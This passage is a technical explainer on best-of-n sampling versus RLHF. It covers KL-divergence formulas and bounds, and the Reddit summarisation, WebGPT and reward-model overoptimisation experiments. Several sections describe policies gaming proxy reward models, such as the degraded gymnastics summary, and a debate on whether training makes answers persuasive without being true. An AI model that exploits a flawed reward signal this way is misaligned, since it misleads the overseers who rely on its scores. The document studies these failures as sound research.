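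(b^n − a^n) × log[(b^n − a^n)/(b − a)]

to the true divergence. The derivation from ranks gives the block a different contribution,

∫ₐᵇ n·u^(n−1) × log(n·u^(n−1)) du,

which treats the top of the block as likelier than the bottom. But every quantile in the block stands for the same text, so there is no such difference between one answer and another. The integral is too large by (b^n − a^n) times the KL divergence between the sloping density within the block and a flat one. Because a KL divergence is never negative, each block's integral is at least as large as its true contribution. Adding up all the integrals gives the formula, so the formula is an upper bound. It also bounds the average divergence over any set of prompts.

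Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound from data-processing inequalities. The simplest of these is that merging outcomes never increases the divergence between two distributions. A language model's answers are, in effect, a continuous ranking with many neighbouring points merged.

Mroueh also bounds the divergence in the other direction, from the base model to best-of-n, at n − 1 − log n. For n = 64, this bound is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 for the divergence from best-of-n to the base model. It is larger because the base model often gives answers from the middle of the ranking, which best-of-64 makes less than 10⁻¹⁵ times as likely. A KL figure for best-of-n therefore means little unless the direction is clear. Comparisons with RLHF normally use the smaller divergence, which averages over answers from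 the new policy.

### When the formula is nearly exact

How much too high can the formula be? Let δ be the probability of the base model's most likely answer. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most

2n(n−1)δ.

A sharper version replaces δ with the probability that two independent answers are identical. Since a batch of n answers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, this version equals four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch. If repeats are very unlikely, the formula is almost exact.

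For n = 64, the factor 2n(n−1) is 8,064. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats. If that maximum probability is instead one in a thousand, the bound is 8 nats, which is too loose to be useful because the formula itself gives only 3.17 nats. The actual gap can be much smaller than the bound. For 1,000 equally likely answers, it is about 0.0002 nats.

In practice, n times the probability of the selected answer is a better guide to the formula's accuracy. Beirami and colleagues find that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is small when this product is far below one and can grow without limit when it is far above one. In their tests on equally likely answers, the true divergence levelled off when n was about as large as the number of possible answers.

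Answer length usually determines which case applies. Suppose the model's most probable token has probability 0.9 at every step. The most probable 500-token answer then has probability of about 10^(−23), so no realistic batch will contain a repeat. The most probable five-token answer has probability 0.59, and if the scorer also ranks it highest, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.53 nats for any n.

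Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on real prompts with Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives a few answers most of the time, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. They chose the four prompts by hand, so the results illustrate the problem without showing how common it is.

Any error in published comparisons that used the formula overstates how far best-of-n moves from the base model, so its true trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as those papers reported. The correction matters little for essays or long summaries, but it could matter a good deal for classification, multiple choice or one-line factual answers.

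### Estimating the divergence from the selected answer

Calculating the true divergence directly requires the probability and score of every possible answer, which is impossible for ordinary text. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and ε, where ε is now the base model's probability for the answer that selection returned:

(1−ε)^n × [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] × log([1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε).

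The calculation assumes that the selected answer is the highest-scoring one and that a block of width ε sits at the top of the ranking. The first part treats everything below the block as continuous, as the original formula does. The second part is the block's exact contribution.

With n = 64 and ε = 1%, the estimate is 3.17 nats, almost the same as the formula's value. With ε = 10%, it falls to 2.29. In the coin-flip model it is 0.69, which is correct. A single estimate can be far off if the probability of the selected answer varies widely from batch to batch, so a researcher should average many estimates.

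The estimate always lies between zero and the formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the true divergence when ε is the probability of the truly highest-scoring answer. The practical version uses the probability of the selected answer instead, and they conjecture that its average is also an upper bound. Tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests support the conjecture.

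The estimator requires access to the probability of a complete answer, which a company that rents a model may not have. The divergence is easier to measure for rewind-and-repeat, because doing so only requires counting draws. If the procedure stops at draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals the divergence on average.

### How much behaviour can change within a few nats

With a scorer that always prefers praise, best-of-64 raises the rate of praise from 1% to 47%. The smallest divergence that could produce this change is

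0.474 × ln(0.474/0.01) + 0.526 × ln(0.526/0.99) ≈ 1.50 nats.

Best-of-64 moves the distribution over complete answers by up to 3.17 nats, about twice as far as it moves the distribution over whether an answer contains praise. Nearly all of the difference comes from batches in which no answer contains praise. The program still picks the highest-scoring answer from these batches, which changes the text in other ways but doesn't affect the rate of praise.

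A KL divergence limits the total change in the distribution, but it doesn't determine where the change occurs. If all 3.17 nats went towards increasing praise, the rate of praise could rise from 1% to 80%.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a simple limit for any behaviour. If two policies have a KL divergence of D nats, the probability of a behaviour can differ between them by at most

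√(D/2).

Because of the square root, small shifts require very little divergence. Moving a behaviour from 50% to 51% takes 0.0002 nats. Moving it from 50% to 60%, a shift ten times as large, takes 0.02 nats, which is a hundred times as much.

Pinsker's limit applies at any starting rate, so it is loose for rare behaviours. The table compares it with the highest rates a policy could reach from starting rates of 1% and 50%.

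| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit on the change | Highest rate from 1% | Highest rate from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 4.5 points | 2% | 54.5% |
| 0.02 | 10 points | 3.6% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 22% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 87 points | 47% | 100% |
| 3.17 | no limit | 80% | 100% |

When the KL divergence is above 2 nats, the inequality allows a change of up to 100 percentage points, so it places no limit on how much a probability can change. Best-of-n first exceeds 2 nats at n = 20.

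The light fine-tuning from the previous section raised the per-sample rate of praise from 1% to 2%, at a divergence of 0.004 nats. Best-of-64 then moves up to 3.17 nats from the fine-tuned model. If the formula is exact, the total divergence from the original model is 3.67 nats, compared with about 3.18 from adding the two divergences.

The extra half a nat arises because KL averages the log ratio over answers from the final policy. Fine-tuning doubled the probability of every answer with praise, which gives each of them a log ratio of ln 2, or 0.69. Selection raises the share of answers with that ratio from 2% to 73%, and 0.73 × 0.69 is about 0.50. A developer who measured each step separately and added the results would underestimate the total by half a nat.

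Beirami and colleagues suggest that their upper bound could help risk-management teams guarantee that a deployed policy doesn't drift too far from a safe base model. The table shows that such a guarantee would be weak for any particular behaviour. If the base model shows a behaviour one time in a million, a policy 3.17 nats away could show it 27% of the time.

Best-of-64 can make a behaviour at most 64 times as common, a limit that the KL divergence doesn't show. A model trained by reinforcement learning to the same KL divergence has no such limit on individual answers. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore pose very different risks from rare behaviours.

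*Catastrophic Goodhart*, an analysis of RLHF published by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward but have no more true value than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true value.

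Suppose one worthless answer has a probability of one in a million, and a fault in the reward model gives it 1,000 extra points. Raising its probability to 1% requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats and adds 10 points to the average score. Best-of-64 would return this answer at most 64 times in a million, however large the error, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

### Nats per answer and nats per token

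The divergences so far are for complete answers. Researchers also report KL per token, which can be hundreds of times smaller. The log ratio of an answer's probabilities is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the divergence for the answer is the sum of the average divergences at each position, with the preceding text drawn from the new policy. A divergence of 10 nats over 500 tokens averages 0.02 nats per token.

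At a typical position, a slight change of 0.02 nats can raise a next-token probability from 50% to at most 60%. Small changes at every position can add up to a very different answer. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a divergence of 0.004 nats. If that figure is per answer, a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers can rise to 2%. If it is per token and answers are 500 tokens long, the total is 2 nats, and the same behaviour can rise to 58%.

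An average per token can also hide a large change at one position. If the first token decides whether an answer opens with praise, a policy can raise the rate of praise from 1% to 47% with a KL divergence of 1.50 nats at that position and none at the other 499. The average is then only 0.003 nats per token, so a developer who looks only at the average would see almost no difference between the two models.

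Length also affects comparisons between methods. The divergence of a best-of-n policy depends on n, so longer answers spread the same total over more tokens. Best-of-512 in the Reddit experiments had a divergence of 5.2 nats, which is about 0.11 nats per token for a summary at the task's 48-token limit. For 5,000-token answers, it would average 0.001 nats per token.

To keep the divergence per token constant as answers get longer, n has to grow exponentially. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) set n = e^(mδ) for answers of m tokens, where δ is now the permitted divergence per token. At 0.02 nats per token, this requires about 22,000 samples for 500 tokens and 485 million for 1,000. They use the simpler limit of log n, and the full formula would require nearly three times as many samples. Reinforcement learning can change every token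 a little without drawing that many samples for each query.

With n chosen this way, Balasundaram and Rameshwar compare best-of-n with the ideal result of reinforcement learning under a KL constraint. They assume that each token depends only on a fixed amount of preceding text and that the score is a sum of local scores along the answer. As answers get longer, the divergence per token between the two policies approaches zero. This limit requires an impractical number of samples, and many real scores depend on the answer as a whole rather than on a sum of local scores.

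They also find when the two policies are identical in the simplest case, a single output with continuous scores. Ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β), while best-of-n multiplies it by n·u^(n−1). The two agree if the score equals β(n−1)·log u, plus any constant. Such scores are close together near the top of the ranking and fall steeply near the bottom. With any other pattern of scores, RLHF and best-of-n assign different probabilities to answers even when their divergence from the base model is the same.

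## Summaries and web answers: best-of-n against RLHF in human comparisons

In two early OpenAI experiments, people judged outputs from both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, the two methods produced similar quality when their average scores were equal. On answers written with a web browser, people preferred best-of-64 to the base model 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning model to the base model 58% of the time. Best-of-64 also used about 64 times as much compute on each question, so this result does not show which method is better for a given amount of compute.

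### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned each model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and used the resulting supervised models as the base models. Hired labellers compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries to provide training data for the reward models. The team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised model.

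Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the same work, reports a rate of 70% for the larger PPO model, or 65% after correcting for length. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models converged on the longest that the task allowed. The reward model rewarded length even more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher in under two-thirds of cases, while human judges preferred it in about three-quarters.

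To study best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller supervised model. They picked the top-scoring summary using each of three reward models and ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference for the summaries picked using ROUGE peaked at a smaller n, and at a substantially lower rate, than for those picked using any of the reward models. With still more samples, the ROUGE picks also got worse much faster. All the candidates came from the same model, so the difference came from how they were scored.

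Labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when their average reward was equal, although the study mentions this in an appendix without giving the data. PPO had moved further from the supervised model to reach the same reward, but labellers apparently saw neither benefit nor harm from the extra distance. Best-of-2048 has a KL divergence of 6.6 nats from the supervised model, compared with 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy.

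Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. OpenAI's post includes an overoptimised summary of a man's question about whether 28 is too old to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", which keeps the rough subject of his question but little else.

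In its 2022 post on proxy objectives, OpenAI put the usual turning point for reinforcement learning on such tasks at around 10 nats. This is only a rule of thumb, since the final PPO policies, which used reward models trained on more comparisons, were at 14 and 18 nats and labellers still preferred their summaries to those the Reddit users had written.

### Answers written with a web browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 a text-only browser and questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step the model issued a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from the passages it had quoted.

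The base model learned to browse and answer by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers, then used it both for PPO and to pick the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 base-model answers.

With models of 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single base-model answer 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer to the base model's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to advantages of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 should beat the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time. The reinforcement learning model gained less than half as much as best-of-64, even though it was nearly four times as far from the base model (about 12 nats, against 3.17). OpenAI's 2022 post also reports a significant boost from best-of-4.

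People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally get a model above 50% in that comparison.

Selecting the best of the reinforcement learning model's answers worked little better than selecting the best of the base model's. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is because both steps optimise the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, and because reinforcement learning makes the answers less varied. As a rough illustration of the effect of variety, suppose scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 64 answers is then on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. If training shrank the standard deviation by 20%, the gain from selection would fall by 0.47 of the original standard deviation, and training would have to raise the average score by that much to break even.

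### One pool of answers for every n

Measuring the quality of best-of-64 directly takes 64 new answers for each observation, and measuring best-of-16 takes another set. Nakano and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer answers in an appendix. They draw one pool of N answers to a question and calculate the average best-of-n result over every possible batch of n answers from that pool.

No one has to list the batches. Rank the answers from 1 to N by the reward model's score, with N the highest. The answer with rank i wins a batch only if the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 ranked below it. It therefore wins a share of the batches equal to

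C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each answer's quality by its share and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the average quality under best-of-n.

The table works this out for an invented pool of four answers. The reward model's favourite is only the second best in quality.

| Rank by reward model | Quality | Share at n = 1 | Share at n = 2 | Share at n = 3 | Share at n = 4 |
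|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated average quality | | 0.550 | 0.683 | 0.675 | 0.600 |

Four answers are enough to show quality rising at n = 2 and then falling. But the estimate for n = 4 depends on a single answer, so a reliable estimate needs a pool much larger than n.

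The method also needs a measure of quality separate from the selection score, because selection favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparisons. Up to n = 64, its predictions matched human preference well. They expected its predictions to be too optimistic at much larger n, when selection would also start to favour answers that the second model overrates.

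The same weights can be used to estimate how often a behaviour appears after selection. Each answer gets a 1 if it shows the behaviour and a 0 if not, and the weighted average is the estimated rate. If only the second-best of four answers opens with praise, the estimated rate of praise is 25% at n = 1, 33% at n = 2, 25% at n = 3 and zero at n = 4.

### Why best-of-64 won

Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the result. The 64 attempts use more computation. They also visit many more websites, so the reward model can judge with hindsight which searches worked. The reward model had been trained mostly on base-model and best-of-n answers, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs very little.

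The extra browsing probably explains part of the lead. Nakano and colleagues found that the written answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than the browsing did. Suppose each accounts for half, the two are independent, and scores are normally distributed. If all 64 answers had to use the same browsing session, selection could act on only half the variance, and its gain in score would fall to √0.5, or 71%, of its full size. The 0.75-point advantage would then shrink to 0.53 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of 63%. This is still above the 58% for reinforcement learning, so on these assumptions the browsing accounts for about half of the lead. One could test this directly by generating 64 answers from one fixed set of references.

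The two methods tied in the Reddit experiment, which involved no browsing. This fits the browsing explanation but supports it only weakly, because Stiennon and colleagues compared policies with equal average reward, while Nakano and colleagues compared finished systems whose average rewards may have differed.

The evidence that the reward model's training data mattered is better. The second reward model in WebGPT predicted human preference well except when reinforcement learning was involved, which suggests that PPO found answers that both reward models overrated. TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, supplied 10% of the questions used for reinforcement learning but only 0.6% of the human comparisons.

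The Reddit data suggest the same explanation. Stiennon and colleagues list the source of every comparison. Only 5.5% of the comparisons used to train the earlier reward model, which PPO overoptimised, included a summary from a reinforcement learning policy, and that policy was just 1.8 nats from its supervised model. For the final reward models, the share was 23%. The study did not vary this share on its own, so the pattern does not prove that unfamiliar summaries caused the failure.

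Poor tuning of PPO is harder to rule out. For the largest model, Nakano and colleagues used human judgements to compare only a couple of limits on KL divergence, and each round of PPO took several hours. Tuning the base model's training and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement learning model. Better tuning of PPO might have restored some of that gap.

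### Better at any cost, or at equal cost

People preferred best-of-64 to reinforcement learning if we ignore the computation each answer requires. When the 175-billion-parameter model can generate only one answer per question, reinforcement learning does better, because best-of-1 is just the base model. Nakano and colleagues found reinforcement learning useful when computation at inference was more limited.

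A fixed amount of compute can also be used to generate several answers from a smaller model. When Nakano and colleagues varied model size and n together, they found it efficient to use some selection but not too much. Their efficient combinations were best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion. The compute needed to generate answers is roughly proportional to parameters times n, so best-of-16 with the 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 times as much as one answer from the largest model, not counting scoring.

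People might like those best-of-16 answers about as much as a single answer from the large reinforcement learning model. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the base model's parameters added roughly 0.09 points to its reward, so the smaller model should start about 0.34 points behind the large base model. If gains grow with n as they do for normally distributed scores, best-of-16 adds about 0.57 points, which puts the smaller model 0.23 ahead of a single answer from the large base model. People would then prefer the best-of-16 answer to the large base model's about 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement learning model's answer. The estimate is much too rough to show which of the two people would prefer, and it ignores the smaller reward model's lower accuracy. It does suggest that most of best-of-64's clear lead depended on its larger budget.

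These comparisons leave out the compute used in training. In the Reddit experiment, PPO generated one million summaries during training. Best-of-64 generates 63 extra summaries per request, reaching a million after about 16,000 requests. Each training summary takes more compute because PPO also updates the weights, and training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Best-of-64 would therefore need more than 16,000 requests to use as much extra compute as PPO training, but a busy service could still reach that point quickly.

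### Later tests of the same scorers in both uses

How well a reward model picks the better of two answers can be a poor guide to its value in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used test of this skill, correlated with worse results after RLHF.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in both best-of-n sampling and RLHF, using the same starting model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. They built a harder benchmark, in which most questions require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Then they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions in areas such as maths, coding and factual recall. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

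Malik and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 3 against 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and training it directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, raised the average to 60.3. PPO reached about the same average with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, provided they suited the model being trained. Above a modest level of accuracy, a more accurate reward model gave little extra benefit in training.

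Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO, and often failed to improve Tulu 3 at all. The largest drops came when the reward model was built on a model from a different lineage, such as Llama Instruct. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the different-lineage runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly.

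A scorer that is good for best-of-n is therefore not always good for reinforcement learning. This may be partly because only reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues, who showed that the spread of a reward model's scores on a given prompt also affects RLHF. A scorer that ranked 16 answers perfectly but gave them almost equal scores would give PPO very little to learn from.

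These results come from automatic benchmarks and an 8-billion-parameter model, so they may not carry over to human preferences or to larger systems. They also can't fully explain WebGPT's results, because its reward model and reinforcement learning model started from the same base model. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend using the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in one's own setup, instead of using the finished reward model.

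## OpenAI's reward-model experiments: gains and losses per unit of KL

The Reddit and WebGPT studies could compare only a few policies, because each comparison needed new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), OpenAI researchers replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which let them measure how quality rose and fell as they optimised harder. They found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same proxy reward, but answer quality peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

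### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. A policy fine-tuned on human demonstrations generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. They kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

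They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO experiments used no KL penalty. For best-of-n, they reused the pooling method from WebGPT and calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n. They shifted all the scores so that the base model averaged zero and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

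For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the study includes the answers that best-of-n selected using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
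| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, while the gold score jumps up and down. Averages over many prompts follow a much smoother curve. The gold model also scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so even its scores only approximate what people want.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural unit because KL grows with the square of a small change. For example, shifting the average of a normal distribution by s standard deviations, without changing its spread, gives a KL divergence of s²/2 nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL divergence.

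For best-of-n, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d).

The team fitted α and β to the data separately for each method, and β here is not the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the curve stops rising sooner. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the location of its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
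|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at one standard deviation above the base model, at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. It falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. The whole gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With values like these, a developer who draws too many samples wastes a lot of computation but still gets better answers than the base model's.

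The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. The team did not test the reinforcement learning formula in this way. That formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the base model, but the alternatives the team tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

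The proxy scores were harder to model. They rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not predict them well at higher divergences.

### Why the gold score rises and then falls

Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the gain that is real is

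variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise).

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score is a rise in the gold score. That share stays the same however strong the selection, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

Some other kind of error must therefore cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to how the proxy scores answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, a proxy might give high scores to answers that are far too long. In their account, noise slows the initial gain, which α measures, and unfamiliar answers produce most of the β term.

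Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, which fits this account if larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better. α also changed smoothly with proxy size for best-of-n, but a single value of α fitted every size for reinforcement learning, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy there came from its smaller β. That benefit can be large because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 would raise the peak gold score from 1.4 to 2.5 and move the peak from 7 to 55 nats of KL.

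Proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the data made little difference. The average test loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The team tried only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

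The fitted law also gives an estimate of the benefit of training in rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold score is βd·log k higher than with a single round. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it cannot hold for very large k, because each step becomes short and the law fails at short distances.

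### The same proxy reward at a higher KL

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given proxy reward, and its gold score peaked and fell at higher KL. The WebGPT policies had shown a similar pattern. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. At first, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy score than best-of-n to produce the same gold score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak.

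Much of PPO's extra KL divergence may come from changes that don't increase the reward. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's rank, so answers with neighbouring scores are changed by almost the same factor. PPO changes weights that affect all of the model's answers. An update that makes answers more accurate may also change their tone or favourite phrases, which adds to the KL divergence even if neither affects the reward.

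When a policy makes small changes in perpendicular directions, its KL divergence is proportional to the sum of the squares of those changes. If it moves one unit in a direction that earns reward and two units in directions that don't, its KL divergence is proportional to 1² + 2² = 5, compared with 1 for the useful change alone.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Ten equal steps in the same direction move a policy ten times as far as one step and produce 100 times the divergence, while ten steps in unrelated directions would produce only about ten times the divergence. The observed growth therefore suggests that successive updates kept pushing the policy in a similar direction. By contrast, the divergence of best-of-n grows only with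 the logarithm of n.

In principle, reinforcement learning can be more efficient than this. The ideal RLHF policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score, earns the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence, so best-of-n can at most equal it. The result therefore applies to PPO as OpenAI ran it, mostly without a KL penalty, and not to the ideal policy that RLHF aims for.

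Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score there. The penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults.

Because the methods use KL so differently, Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how much optimisation each has applied. OpenAI's post on proxy objectives from the same year also says that "not all nats are equal". A large divergence may consist mostly of changes that nobody would notice or care about, while a small one may contain what Gao and colleagues call "extremely small but well targeted perturbations", which could change a model's behaviour substantially. The light fine-tuning described earlier had a divergence of only 0.004 nats, but after best-of-n selection it could greatly change how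 often users saw praise.

### The dispute over broken correlations

In an online discussion in 2022, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than selection at the same proxy reward. Those who thought it was argued that people's approval is usually correlated with the truth, and that selection keeps this correlation because it only chooses among answers the base model already gives. Training changes the process that produces the answers, so it could make them more persuasive without making them more likely to be true.

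One of them illustrated this with two normal variables, truth and persuasiveness, each with a standard deviation of one and with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Picking the most persuasive of 1,000 answers raises persuasiveness by 3.24 on average and truth by half as much, or 1.62. Training could instead raise average persuasiveness by 3.24 and leave truth unchanged. The average score would be the same in both cases, but only selection would make the answers more truthful.

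Others replied that a KL penalty works against such a change. In this example, raising persuasiveness by 3.24 requires a divergence of at least 5.25 nats, and the policy that achieves this minimum also raises truth by 1.62, exactly as selection does. Raising persuasiveness by the same amount without raising truth takes 7 nats, because it produces many answers that are very persuasive but not especially true, which are rare in the base model. The ideal policy under a KL penalty therefore preserves the correlation between persuasiveness and truth.

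Real training may not reach that ideal. Another example in the discussion was a model that blends the outputs of three internal components and can only change how much weight each one gets. Training it for persuasiveness puts all the weight on the most persuasive component, even if that component makes the answers less true. No choice of weights reproduces the ideal policy, but selection doesn't require one that does.

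Defenders of reinforcement learning also pointed out that selection fails when it is extreme enough. Approval and truth may rise together over most of the ranking but stop doing so among the answers people like best. Best-of-n may seem safer than reinforcement learning only because nobody applies enough selection to make it fail. Reinforcement learning can easily produce a policy 30 nats from the base model, while best-of-n would need more than ten trillion samples per query to get that far.

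Gao and colleagues' results gave both sides some support. If training weakened the correlation, we would expect the larger gap between proxy and gold scores seen early in PPO training. The higher peak later is harder to explain this way, and the general similarity of the two curves suggests that any such damage was modest. But one participant objected that the gold model only imitates human approval. The experiment measures how well a small reward model tracks a larger one, which doesn't address the disputed question of how well approval tracks the truth.

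### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let K be the KL divergence that a developer allows and M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

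σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit combines two simpler ones, both for normally distributed rewards. Raising the average reward by s standard deviations takes at least s²/2 nats of KL, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-1,000 sampling with a perfect scorer uses 5.91 nats and gains 3.24σ, close to the limit of 3.44σ.

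The other limit comes from the data. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and gives the developer no information about any others. On average, only 2pM of the covered answers are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact reward of each relevant answer could only pick the best, and the best of N normally distributed rewards averages at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the combined limit.

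On this account, K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger K allows more optimisation than the data can support. More data helps only slowly, because the square root of log M rises by just 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

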